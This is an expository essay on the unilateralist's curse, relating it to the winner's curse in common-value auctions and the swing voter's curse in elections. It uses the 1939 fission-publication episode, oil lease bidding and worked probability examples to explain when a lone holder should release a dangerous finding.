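# The winner's curse, the swing voter's curse and the logic of unilateral release

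## A decision that any one holder can take alone

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful actions too often when any member can act alone and each relies on her own judgment. It can happen even when every member means well, because each judges the action with some error and the one who most overestimates its value is the one who acts. Similar effects occur in auctions and voting. The winner's curse is the tendency of the winning bidder to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, when the item is worth the same to everyone. The swing voter's curse is the loss that a poorly informed voter causes when her vote decides the outcome against better-informed voters. The unilateralist's curse applies closely to publishing a scientific finding with dangerous uses, because one publication is enough to release it and nobody can take it back.

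Physicists faced such a choice in the spring of 1939. Two teams at Columbia University in New York, and a third in Paris under Frédéric Joliot, had independently found that splitting uranium nuclei give off neutrons. The result made a chain reaction conceivable, and perhaps a bomb, in the same weeks that German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working at Columbia, wanted the laboratories outside the dictatorships to keep such results among themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority, and the Columbia teams asked their journal to hold back papers they had already submitted. Then Joliot's team published. Szilard's circle cabled Paris to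 ask the team not to publish further results, and won promises of support from leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington. Joliot answered in early April that he would publish. His team's next paper appeared on 22 April, the Columbia teams let their own papers go to print, and physicists in Britain and Germany who learned of the French results alerted their governments.

Each team in this episode was a *holder*, a person or group able to release the finding without anyone else's consent. *Release* means making the finding public, which takes only one holder and cannot be undone. The *value of release*, V, is the true net benefit of release to everyone. It is negative if release does more harm than good, and it is the same whoever releases. No holder can observe V, but each has a private *estimate* of it, which equals V plus an *error*. The *prior* is what people believe about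 V before anyone makes an estimate. A holder's *threshold*, T, is the lowest estimate at which she releases.

The estimates of 1939 differed among people who knew each other well and had much the same facts. In his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard describes asking Fermi why he had dismissed secrecy. Fermi replied that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him for a number, he said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. As Szilard tells it, both he and Fermi wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

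Some of the errors can be traced. Joliot's team turned down the proposal partly because an American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already announced the same discovery, which made secrecy seem too late. At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of the department, made the final decision. By Szilard's account, Pegram chose to publish partly because Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who knew of the results and had concluded that the news was out. Rabi was mistaken, because the physicist had learned of the results from Szilard under a pledge of secrecy.

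The French had mixed motives. Weart reports that they also feared that rivals would eclipse them and that losing priority would cost them money for work on nuclear power. But they believed in good faith that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they were right about the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind.

### Where the idea comes from

The name and the first model come from *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The published version is *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Both open with an invented case close to the one above, in which a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous variant of a virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it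 at a conference.

Their historical examples also include Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed the same release of neutrons in 1939 and assumed, correctly, that others could notice it too. At first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that the likelihood of a German bomb justified disclosure, and he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that he thereby "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project, which is more than the record supports. According to the US Department of Energy's short biography, *Joseph Rotblat*, he raised the question in November 1939 with James Chadwick, the physicist he worked for at Liverpool, and Chadwick began secret research three days later. The Liverpool results were one of several contributions to the 1941 British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Weart adds that George Thomson, another British physicist, had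 decided to warn the government months earlier, after the French paper. Rotblat's story is a better example of error than of one person starting a project alone. He left the American bomb project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and he came to think that he had overestimated the German threat.

Australia's rabbits are a clearer case of a harmful release. Many settlers could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so for the hunting. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm." Genetic evidence supports the claim that one release was enough. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) sequenced 62 rabbits from across the mainland and traced 57 of them, which formed a single closely related group,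 to Austin's consignment of 24 animals. They also report that people had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, but that those animals, mostly of domestic stock, either died out or stayed where they were. Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry and spread. The harm therefore depended on who released rabbits and which rabbits he released, whereas in the model V is the same for every holder. A written finding fits that assumption better than a shipment of animals does, since its content is much the same whichever laboratory publishes it.

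The case closest to the subject of release dates from 1979, when staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more damage than disclosure would. As far as anyone knew, four governments already held the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong. Under their model, we would expect one holder to publish while several stay silent when V is negative, but this can also occur when V is positive and the silent holders are wrong. We cannot tell which happened in a single case without independent knowledge of V.

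### The naive rule

Suppose there are N holders. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus an error, and the errors are drawn independently from the same distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that an error is no greater than t. Each holder follows the *naive rule* of releasing whenever her evidence alone makes V look positive. In the simplest version, she releases whenever her estimate is above zero, so T = 0.

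Now let V be negative, so that nobody should release. A holder stays silent if V plus her error comes out at zero or below, which happens when her error is no greater than −V. The probability of that is F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N holders stay silent is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them releases is what remains:

P(someone releases) = 1 − F(−V)^N

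The table shows percentages calculated from the formula for a finding with V = −1 and errors from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harm therefore equals one standard deviation of a holder's error.

| Number of holders | Chance that someone releases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

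Bostrom and colleagues use the same numbers and write that the chance passes 50% at four holders. The formula gives a chance just under 50% for four holders and clearly over 50% for five, but the discrepancy is too small to affect their conclusions.

The 15.9% in the top row is the chance that a single holder gets the sign of V wrong. Individual holders are equally reliable in every row, so each member of a group of twenty still has an 84.1% chance of correctly staying silent. But the group stays silent only if all twenty are right.

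The chance of a wrongful release depends on how harmful release would be. With five holders, the formula gives an 84.2% chance of release when V is −0.5, a mildly harmful finding, and 10.9% when V is −2. The chance is 50% when V is about −1.13. Very harmful findings are less likely to be released than mildly harmful ones because it takes a rarer error to make them look good, but adding holders raises the chance that someone makes such an error. Bostrom and colleagues prove in their notes that, for any negative V, the probability of a wrongful release approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and V is so far below zero that no possible error could make it look positive.

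A large group of naive holders hardly ever withholds a beneficial finding. If V is +1, the group fails to release only when every holder's estimate of V is negative. A single holder makes that mistake 15.9% of the time, while five holders all make it about once in ten thousand cases. Nearly all of a large naive group's mistakes are therefore harmful releases.

### Why good intentions and unbiased estimates do not help

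Suppose five laboratories have a finding with V = −1 and estimate its value at −2.3, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.4. These numbers are invented but typical of what the model produces. Their average is −0.96, so pooling the estimates would show almost exactly how harmful release would be. The four laboratories with negative estimates hold back, but the fifth releases the finding because its own estimate is positive.

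Every laboratory in this example wants what is best for everyone, and they disagree only about the facts. Appealing to the fifth laboratory's conscience would accomplish nothing, because it already believes it is doing the right thing. Selfish motives, such as the rivalry that played a part in Paris, are another source of bad releases. A selfish holder may release something that is good for her and bad for others, or may overestimate her own gain. The formula assumes neither fault, so removing both would not change the percentages in the table.

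The estimates in the model are also unbiased, with errors that average zero and are as likely to be too low as too high. The group tilts towards release because the highest of the five estimates decides the outcome and the four lower ones have no effect. If the average estimate decided, errors in opposite directions would largely cancel. Bostrom and colleagues call this tilt the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a group's collective judgment tends towards the truth as the group grows, provided its members are right more often than not and err independently. Adding members improves the average estimate, but it also pushes the highest one further above the truth.

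Real people may also be biased. If scientists overrate the benefits of publishing because they are enthusiastic about their own discoveries, harmful releases become more frequent, but that would happen even with a single holder, so it is a separate problem from the curse. General pessimism would have the opposite effect. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it could offset the curse in some intermediate cases, though they suspect that such cases are rare. In a large enough group, someone will still overestimate the benefits by enough to release.

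The same reasoning applies in reverse when a group can act only if every member agrees. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example, though they grant that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than differing views of the common good.

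### What one estimate is worth

An obvious reply is that the fifth laboratory took its own estimate too literally. It knew its judgment was fallible, so it should have discounted the estimate before acting on it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) recommends a standard way to do this for decision analysis in general, which is to treat the estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with the prior.

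Suppose that, before anyone studies the finding, V is as likely to be good as bad, with a prior that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the errors also have mean 0 and variance 1. Bostrom and colleagues make the same assumptions when they calculate how much caution a group needs. A holder now gets an estimate x. Estimates vary for two reasons, because findings really differ in value and because holders make errors, and with these numbers each source contributes the same amount of variance. On average, then, half of any estimate reflects V and the other half is error. The expected value of release, given the estimate, is

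E(V | x) = x/2

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given evidence, gives this result exactly. The probability of a particular V given x is proportional to the prior probability of V times the probability of the error x − V. For the two bell curves, that product is proportional to exp(−V²/2) × exp(−(x − V)²/2). Completing the square turns it into exp(−(V − x/2)²) times a factor that does not involve V, so the result is a bell curve centred on x/2 with variance 1/2. For other variances, a holder should multiply her estimate by the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. If the prior variance were still 1 but the errors had a variance of 3, she should keep a quarter of her estimate.

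The fifth laboratory, with its estimate of +0.4, should therefore expect a benefit of 0.2. This is positive, so it still releases. With this prior, a holder who updates correctly has the same threshold, T = 0, as one who takes her estimate at face value, so every figure in the table stays the same. If she were the only holder, no other threshold would do better on average.

A more pessimistic prior raises the threshold. If holders believe that findings of this type have a mean value of −1, with the variances as before, the expected value becomes (x − 1)/2, and a holder releases only when her estimate exceeds 1. For a finding with V = −1, a lone holder now releases 2.3% of the time, but at least one of five holders releases in 10.9% of cases, and at least one of twenty in 36.9%. The threshold is 1 in each case because the calculation doesn't include the number of other holders or what they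 may have concluded. A holder can therefore have an accurate prior and weigh her own evidence correctly, yet still follow the naive rule.

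## The winner's curse: why the highest estimate is too high

The fifth laboratory in the earlier example put the value of release at +0.4 when it was −1, an error of 1.4. An error of that size is not unusual in a group of five. When five holders make unbiased estimates with standard normal errors, the most positive error averages 1.16. The laboratory cannot tell from its own data that its estimate is the highest, but if it is the only one of the five that wants to release, its estimate must be. Economists worked out how to allow for this in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate tends to overpay.

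### The largest of several errors

When there are two estimates of the same V, the error of the higher one equals the average of the two errors plus half the distance between them. The average of the two errors is zero in the long run, because some pairs of estimates come out too high and others too low. The distance is never negative, and for standard normal errors it averages 1.13, so the error of the higher estimate averages half of that, 0.56. The bias comes from picking the higher estimate, since each estimate is unbiased by itself.

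The table shows how fast the highest estimate moves away from the truth and the average approaches it as the group grows. The calculations assume independent standard normal errors.

| Number of estimates | Expected largest error | Chance that the largest error is positive | Standard deviation of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 96.9% | 0.45 |
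| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.9% | 0.10 |

The expected largest error grows quickly over the first few estimates and more slowly after that. Going from one estimate to five raises it by 1.16, while going from ten to a hundred raises it by only 0.97. The excess is proportional to the size of the errors, so if the errors were half as large, the highest of five estimates would exceed V by 0.58 on average. The excess doesn't depend on V, so the highest of five estimates is too high by the same average amount whether the finding is valuable or harmful.

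### Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

The US government sells drilling rights on the outer continental shelf by sealed bids. Nobody knows how much oil lies under a tract, but any oil there is worth about the same to whichever company extracts it. Economists call this a *common value*. By contrast, when a painting is bought purely for pleasure, each bidder knows what it is worth to her. A rival's lower bid reflects the rival's taste and gives her no reason to change her mind.

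In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining bought almost every tract it bid on at one Gulf sale and was then short of money for a couple of years. *Bidding Science Saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, tells the story as recalled by Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department. Management asked the researchers for a better way to bid. At the next sale, everyone tried to correct the problem separately. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and Capen's colleague William Campbell took off about 30%. Together, these cuts made the company's bids so low that it bought nothing.

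Campbell and another colleague, Robert Clapp, then built a computer simulation that played out each auction 20,000 times. This work led to a strategy of bidding only about 30% of a tract's estimated value, adjusted for the competition and the uncertainty of the estimate. Capen recalls that many managers disliked it, because lower bids win fewer leases and the results of a purchase might not be known for five or ten years.

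Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their argument in 1971 as *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, the paper that gave the winner's curse its name. They had noticed that the industry was earning less in the Gulf than it had expected. They wrote that the Gulf since 1950 had paid off at "something less than the local credit union" (quoted in Thaler, 1988, *The Winner's Curse*). They also showed that, among serious competitors, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes a hundred times. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up.

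They explained that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its geologists could be right on average about all the tracts they assess and still be too optimistic about the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper in *Operations Research*, tested this reasoning with a formal model and found that it holds well beyond oil and gas leases. Capen and his co-authors also noted that a buyer often gets a property because someone else has already looked at it and turned it down, which should make the buyer wonder who was right. They expected the problem to get worse with more competitors, and wrote that a bidder who beats two or three others may feel fine, but one who beats 50 should feel "ill."

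The spread of bids fits this account without proving it, as Thaler points out, and many economists doubted that experienced companies would keep making the same expensive mistake. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, mention the simpler possibility that talk of a curse helped oil companies get their rivals to bid less. Capen's recollections partly support this. He says the researchers saw the advantage of telling the whole industry, and the vice-president for research recognised the plan as "legalized collusion." But he also says the company had used the strategy for its own bids since 1967, four years before the paper came out, which it had no reason to do if the argument was only a signal to competitors. In any case, the statistical argument does not depend on why the company published it.

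Thaler suggests demonstrating the effect in a classroom by filling a jar with coins, counting them, and auctioning the jar to the students. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, because people are cautious, but the winning bid will probably be above it. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran auctions of this kind with business students. For a jar worth $8, the average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

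The term "winner's curse" has more than one meaning. Thaler distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who makes a smaller profit than she expected. Kagel and Levin reserve the term for bidders' failure to allow for the fact that the highest estimate tends to be too high, and they complain that many theorists use it for the size of the adjustment a sensible bidder makes. The highest estimate still tends to be too high when every bidder allows for this, because somebody still has to have the highest estimate. But a bidder who makes the right adjustment avoids losing money on average.

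### How much the winner should subtract

In the model Kagel and Levin used for their laboratory auctions, the correction is easy to calculate. The experimenter picks V at random from a wide range, with every value equally likely. Each bidder then gets an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between V − ε and V + ε. Suppose ε is $12 million and four oil companies estimate the value of a tract.

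Their estimates fall at random on a stretch of values 24 wide, with V in the middle. Four random points divide such a stretch into five gaps, which average 4.8 each. The highest estimate is therefore 4.8 below the top of the stretch on average, and so 7.2 above V. With N companies there are N + 1 gaps averaging 2ε/(N + 1), so the highest estimate exceeds V by

ε − 2ε/(N + 1) = ε(N − 1)/(N + 1)

A company does not know V, however. It knows only its own estimate, which we can take to be 100. Before the auction, it should think that V is equally likely to be anywhere from 88 to 112, with an average of 100. The news that its estimate was the highest changes these odds, because some values of V make that outcome much likelier than others:

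- If V is 88, an estimate of 100 is the highest anyone could get, so all three rivals are sure to be lower.
- If V is 94, each rival has a three-in-four chance of being lower, and all three are lower 42% of the time.
- If V is 100, each rival has an even chance, and all three are lower 12.5% of the time.
- If V is 106, all three are lower only 1.6% of the time, and if V is 112 it cannot happen.

In general, the chance that all the rivals have lower estimates is ((x − V + ε)/2ε)^(N−1), where x is the company's own estimate. Weighting each possible V by this chance and taking the average gives

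E(V | my estimate is x and it is the highest) = x − ε(N − 1)/(N + 1)

For the company with an estimate of 100, that comes to 92.8 with four bidders, so it should subtract 7.2 from its estimate. With seven bidders, it should subtract 9. Kagel and Levin express these amounts as 60% and 75% of ε. They call the correction large relative to the range of sensible adjustments, since V can never be more than ε below the estimate. The formula applies when the estimate is well inside the range from which the experimenter picks V. Near either end, a bidder can rule out some values of V and make a more precise calculation.

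An ordinary profit margin does not replace this correction. Suppose each of the four companies bids 5 less than its estimate. The company with the highest estimate still wins, and on average it pays 2.2 more than the tract is worth. Bazerman and Samuelson's general explanation for winners' losses is that the winner's overestimate is often larger than the margin it left.

### The further discount for profit

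A company that wins with a bid of 92.8 only breaks even on average, so it does better to bid less. If the lower bid loses, the company misses a purchase that would have earned it nothing on average, and if the lower bid still wins, the company keeps the difference. Companies would make this reduction for bargaining reasons even if each knew exactly what the tract was worth to it. In practice bidders make both reductions at once, which economists call *bid shading*.

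How far a company can safely lower its bid depends on how many rivals could outbid it. Auction theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules that no bidder would gain by abandoning alone. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. For bidders who care only about their average profit, Kagel and Levin give the extra discount for profit in such an auction as 2ε/(N + 1), where N is the number of bidders. With ε = 12, the discount is 4.8 for four bidders and 3 for seven.

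Adding this to the correction for the winner's curse gives a simple result:

ε(N − 1)/(N + 1) + 2ε/(N + 1) = ε

A company should therefore bid about 12 less than its estimate, however many rivals it has. (The exact formula includes another term, which becomes negligible once the estimate is well above the bottom of the range.) With an estimate of 100, it bids 88, which is also the lowest value the tract could have, so it cannot lose money.

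With more rivals, a low bid is more likely to lose, so each bidder has a reason to bid higher. But the winner is also more likely to have badly overestimated V, which is a reason to bid lower. When the number of bidders rises from four to seven in this model, the correction for the winner's curse grows by 1.8 and the discount for profit shrinks by 1.8, so the two changes cancel.

They may not cancel exactly if the errors have a different distribution. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Kagel says that a company in a petroleum auction should shade its bid a little more once there are more than two or three bidders, although many people would expect a crowded auction to call for a higher bid.

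### Why a second-price bidder should imagine a tie

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows exactly what the item is worth to her should bid that amount, because her bid decides only whether she buys, and someone else's bid sets the price. With a common value she does not know what the item is worth, so she needs another rule. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, prove that the bidders are in equilibrium if each of them bids

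E(V | my estimate is x and the best rival's is also x)

The best rival is the one with the highest estimate among the other bidders. A tie with that rival almost never happens, but it is worth planning for because it is the only case in which a small change to her bid makes any difference. If the best rival's estimate is well below hers, she wins and pays the same price whether she bids slightly more or slightly less. If it is well above hers, she loses either way. Raising her bid slightly matters only when the best rival is just ahead of her, and lowering it slightly only when the best rival is just behind.

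We can check the rule in the example with four companies. A company with an estimate of 100 imagines that the best rival also has an estimate of 100 and that the other two rivals have lower ones. The calculation is the same as before, except that only N − 2 rivals have to be lower, so the expected value is x − ε(N − 2)/N. The company therefore bids 94, and its rivals also bid 6 less than their estimates.

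Suppose the best rival's estimate is 90. The company wins and pays 84. Given its win and the price, the tract is worth 91.5 on average, so the company makes a good purchase. If the best rival's estimate is 110, the company would have to bid more than 104 to win, and the tract would be worth only 103.2 on average. The company's bid of 94 therefore wins the tract in the first case and avoids an expected loss in the second.

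In their proof, Milgrom and Weber make the same comparison for every possible rival estimate y. The price is what a bidder with an estimate of y would think the item was worth in a tie. If our bidder's estimate, x, is above y, her evidence is more favorable than the evidence behind that price, and she gains by winning. If x is below y, her evidence is less favorable, and she would lose money by winning. If she bids her own tie value, she wins the auction when y is below x and loses it when y is above x. Their theorem does not require independent errors.

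The next table compares the two kinds of auction for a company with an estimate of 100, again calculated with ε = 12.

| Number of bidders | Expected value if the company has the highest estimate | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 88 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 92.8 | 88 | 94.0 |
| 7 | 91.0 | 88 | 91.4 |
| 20 | 89.1 | 88 | 89.2 |

In a first-price auction, a rational bidder should bid less than the item's expected value given that she wins, because bidding that amount would only let her break even. In a second-price auction, she should bid more than that value. It is an average over all the cases in which she wins, including those where the best rival's estimate was far lower than hers. Those cases lower the expected value, but they also lower the price she pays, so they give her no reason to reduce her bid. Bostrom and colleagues write that rational bidders bid the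 expected value given that they win. This common description of bid shading is wrong in every row of the table, and it becomes roughly right only with many bidders, when all three figures are close together.

With two bidders, a second-price bidder shouldn't shade her bid at all. If the only other company has the same estimate as hers, she has no reason to think that 100 is too high. She still profits on average, because when she wins she pays her rival's bid, which is based on a lower estimate.

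### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

The winner's curse is easy to confuse with regression to the mean, the tendency of a second measurement to fall closer to the mean than an extreme first one. The holder who halved her estimate in the earlier example was correcting for regression to the mean. That correction applies to a single estimate with no rivals, and it raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones, so an estimate of −1 becomes −0.5.

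In the uniform model, the winner's curse occurs without any regression to the mean. Every value of V near 100 is equally likely before the auction, so a company with an estimate of 100 has no reason to move it up or down. It subtracts 7.2 only because three rivals had lower estimates. When the prior favours some values over others, a bidder has to correct for both effects. With the same prior and errors as in the halving example, a bidder with an estimate of 1 should expect V to be 0.5. If she learns that her only rival had a lower estimate, she should expect about 0.27.

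The optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler named in a 2006 paper, is closer to the winner's curse because it also comes from picking the highest of several estimates. One person estimates the value of many options and chooses the one that looks best. Even if all her estimates are unbiased, she tends to choose an option she has overestimated, so on average it is worth less than she estimated. If three options are all really worth 0 and her errors are standard normal, the one that looks best will seem to be worth 0.85 on average.

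A holder can remove this bias by weighing her own evidence correctly. Suppose she has five findings, whose values vary independently according to the prior above, and she wants to know the value of the most promising one. Her highest estimate averages 1.64. She halves it, as she would any of the five, and gets 0.82 on average, which is also the average true value of the finding she picks. Choosing the best of the five creates no further bias, because she has already seen all five estimates and allowed for the error in each.

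Now suppose that five holders each estimate the value V of one finding. The highest of their estimates averages 1.16. If the holder who made it halves it, she gets 0.58 on average, but the average value of these findings is 0, because every finding, good or bad, has a highest estimate. Halving corrects for the error in her own estimate but takes no account of the other four estimates of the same V. She has not seen them, but if she knows that hers is the highest, she can infer that they are all lower.

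The same point explains why some auctions reduce the curse. In an open auction with rising prices, bidders see when their rivals drop out and learn something about what those rivals believed. Milgrom and Weber show that this information weakens the winner's curse and lets bidders bid more, so sellers generally get higher prices than in sealed second-price auctions.

### What carries over to release

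When holders are naive, the highest estimate determines release much as it determines who wins an auction, even if the holders never meet or compare figures. The expected errors in the first table therefore apply to release unchanged. The remedy is also broadly the same. A bidder has to consider what her rivals must have estimated if she wins, and a holder has to consider what the other holders must have estimated if her choice makes a difference.

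Unilateral release differs slightly from an auction, however, because several holders can release the same finding, while only one bidder can win. If a second holder's estimate is also above the threshold for release, the finding comes out anyway, and the first holder's choice changes nothing even if her estimate is the highest. Her choice matters only if every other holder's estimate is too low for release. Bostrom and colleagues treat these two conditions as one when they advise a holder to assume both that she is the most optimistic and that everyone else is against going ahead.

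Release also has no price. A company that learns that a tract is probably worth 92.8, and not 100, can still make money by buying it for 88, but a holder cannot make a harmful release worthwhile by offering less for it. She can only release or stay silent, so she needs to know only whether V is positive on average in the cases where her choice matters. She has no reason to discount further for profit, and she doesn't need the second-price rule. Bostrom and colleagues are wrong to treat the expected value given a win as the right amount to bid, but this doesn't undermine their advice about release, because the corresponding expected value for release is the right number to compare with zero.

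The absence of a price also changes which errors matter. In a first-price auction, an overestimate raises the winner's bid, so it costs her money whether the tract is good or bad. An overestimate of the value of release does harm only when it makes a harmful finding look beneficial. If V is +2, the highest of five estimates averages 3.16, and a holder who releases on that estimate still makes the right choice.

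Auctions and releases also differ in who bears the loss. Kagel and Levin observe that who wins a pure common-value auction does not affect efficiency, because the item is worth the same to everyone. A winner who overpays loses money that the seller gains. A harmful release leaves everyone worse off, including the holders who kept quiet. A company that shades its bids correctly can protect itself even if its rivals keep overbidding, because it loses those auctions to them. A holder who makes the right correction can still be harmed, because a less careful holder may release the finding.

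Bidders also have a motive for secrecy that well-meaning holders lack. Milgrom and Weber report that in equilibrium a first-price bidder earns nothing on average if another bidder has all of her information, so she has reason to keep her estimate to herself. Holders who all want the best outcome would gain from comparing their estimates. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that holders may not know who the others are, and that sharing the evidence behind an estimate may itself spread the dangerous information.

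## The swing voter's curse: judging a vote by the case where it matters

A holder has no bid to lower, so her position is closer to a voter's than to a bidder's. A vote is *pivotal*, or decisive, if changing it could change who wins. With two candidates, that happens when the other votes are tied or one candidate leads by a single vote. In every other case, the same candidate wins whether the voter chooses either candidate or stays home.

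The idea of the pivotal vote may explain why some people leave part of a ballot blank. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) begins with the 1994 Illinois elections, in which about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. At least 960,000 people therefore went to the polls but skipped the question. The effort of getting there cannot explain this, and neither can fatigue with a long ballot, because Illinois puts constitutional questions first. Feddersen and Pesendorfer propose that people who know little about a question can do better by leaving it to those who know more, even if they have an opinion and voting takes no effort.

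### Why an uninformed voter may do better to abstain

In their simplest example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive or cheap. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is not. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many voters do. The others know only that the alternative has a 90% chance of being expensive.

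Suppose that all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, which each of them thinks is very probably better. Votes for the alternative then come only from informed voters, and only when it is cheap. An uninformed vote can be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the alternative, so an uninformed voter is backing the wrong side whenever her vote matters. She would do better to switch. But if all the uninformed voters switch, the only votes for the status quo come from people who know that the alternative is expensive. An uninformed voter whose vote matters should then have stayed with the status quo.

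Abstaining avoids the problem. If the other uninformed voters abstain, the informed voters all vote the same way, and one more vote can matter only if there is exactly one informed voter. Even then, it changes the outcome only by disagreeing with that person, which turns a correct result into a tie settled by a coin toss. A vote for the status quo then leads to the wrong result 5% of the time (a 10% chance that the status quo is worse, times the coin toss), and a vote for the alternative does so 45% of the time, while abstaining never does. The uninformed voter can be right to be 90% confident in the status quo and still have no good reason to vote for it.

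The general model has two states of the world, and a different candidate is better in each. It adds partisans of each candidate, who support their candidate in both states. Independents want the better candidate, and each of them either learns the state or knows only the prior. The candidate with more votes wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. Partisans and informed independents have an obvious best vote, so only the uninformed independents have a real decision to make.

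The swing voter's curse, in the exact form that Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove, is that an uninformed independent who would be equally happy voting for either candidate is strictly better off abstaining. Because every informed independent votes for the better candidate, the worse candidate is more likely than the better one to be exactly one vote behind. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to spoil a correct result than to fix a wrong one. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, a comment on the original paper, Fey and Kim (2000) identified and corrected a mistake in one of the proof's equations, and the result still holds.

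### Offsetting the partisans

Abstaining is not always best, because partisans may outnumber the informed voters. Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate in which 36% of voters are partisans of candidate A, 28% are partisans of candidate B, and 36% are independents, about one in ten of whom is informed.

If every uninformed independent abstained, A would start with a lead of 8 percentage points, and the informed independents, who make up only 3.6% of the electorate, could not overturn it. A would win a large election even when B was better. An uninformed voter who thinks about the case where her vote matters will notice that a close result is much more likely when B is better, because the informed votes then narrow A's lead instead of widening it. With 1,000 other people in the electorate, a calculation from these shares gives about a 0.4% chance of an exact tie if B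 is better, and less than one in a million if A is. Since a tie is more than 5,000 times as likely if B is better, even a voter who began 99% sure that A was better should vote for B.

If all the uninformed independents did this, B would be far ahead and the same reasoning would favour A. They reach an equilibrium when just enough of them vote for B to cancel A's partisan lead and the rest abstain. The share of a large electorate that abstains is then

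abstention = i(1 − q) − |a − b|

where i is the share of independents, q is the fraction of independents who are informed, and a and b are the two partisan shares. With the numbers above, this is 0.36 × 0.9 − 0.08, or about 24%. Each uninformed independent votes for B about a quarter of the time and otherwise stays out. A's partisans on one side, and B's partisans and their uninformed helpers on the other, now each make up 36% of the electorate, and the informed 3.6% decide the election. They do so by a margin of about 5% of the votes cast.

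When voters in the model behave this way, the probability that the electorate chooses the same winner as a fully informed electorate approaches 1 as the electorate grows. (If one side's partisans outnumber the other side's partisans and the independents together, they win whatever anyone knows.) Suppose instead that everyone votes on her own information alone, partisan support is equal and informed voters are few. The uninformed then all vote for the candidate that the prior favours, who wins in both states. The probability that a large electorate chooses the wrong candidate is therefore the prior probability of the less likely state.

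The prior does not appear in the formula for abstention. In a large electorate, the information in a close result outweighs almost any opinion the voters started with. In a small electorate it may not, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer note that a strong enough prior can still determine how people vote. This matters for release because a finding may have only a handful of holders.

Holders also differ from these voters because each holder has some evidence, whereas voters in the model have either certainty or no evidence. *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the argument to cases in between by letting expertise vary continuously, so that every citizen leans at least slightly towards one side. Many still ignore their own evidence and abstain, because their peers are more likely to vote for the better policy than for the worse one.

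### Condorcet's theorem and sincere voting

The idea that people should sometimes set aside their own evidence seems to conflict with the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for members who are independent, equally reliable and right more often than not. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows, taking odd numbers to avoid ties. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

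Independence is hard to satisfy, because people share evidence and ways of thinking even if they never talk to each other. The theorem also assumes that people vote *sincerely*, each choosing the option that her own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium, even when everyone wants the group to be right, because a member who expects the others to vote sincerely may do better by voting against her own evidence.

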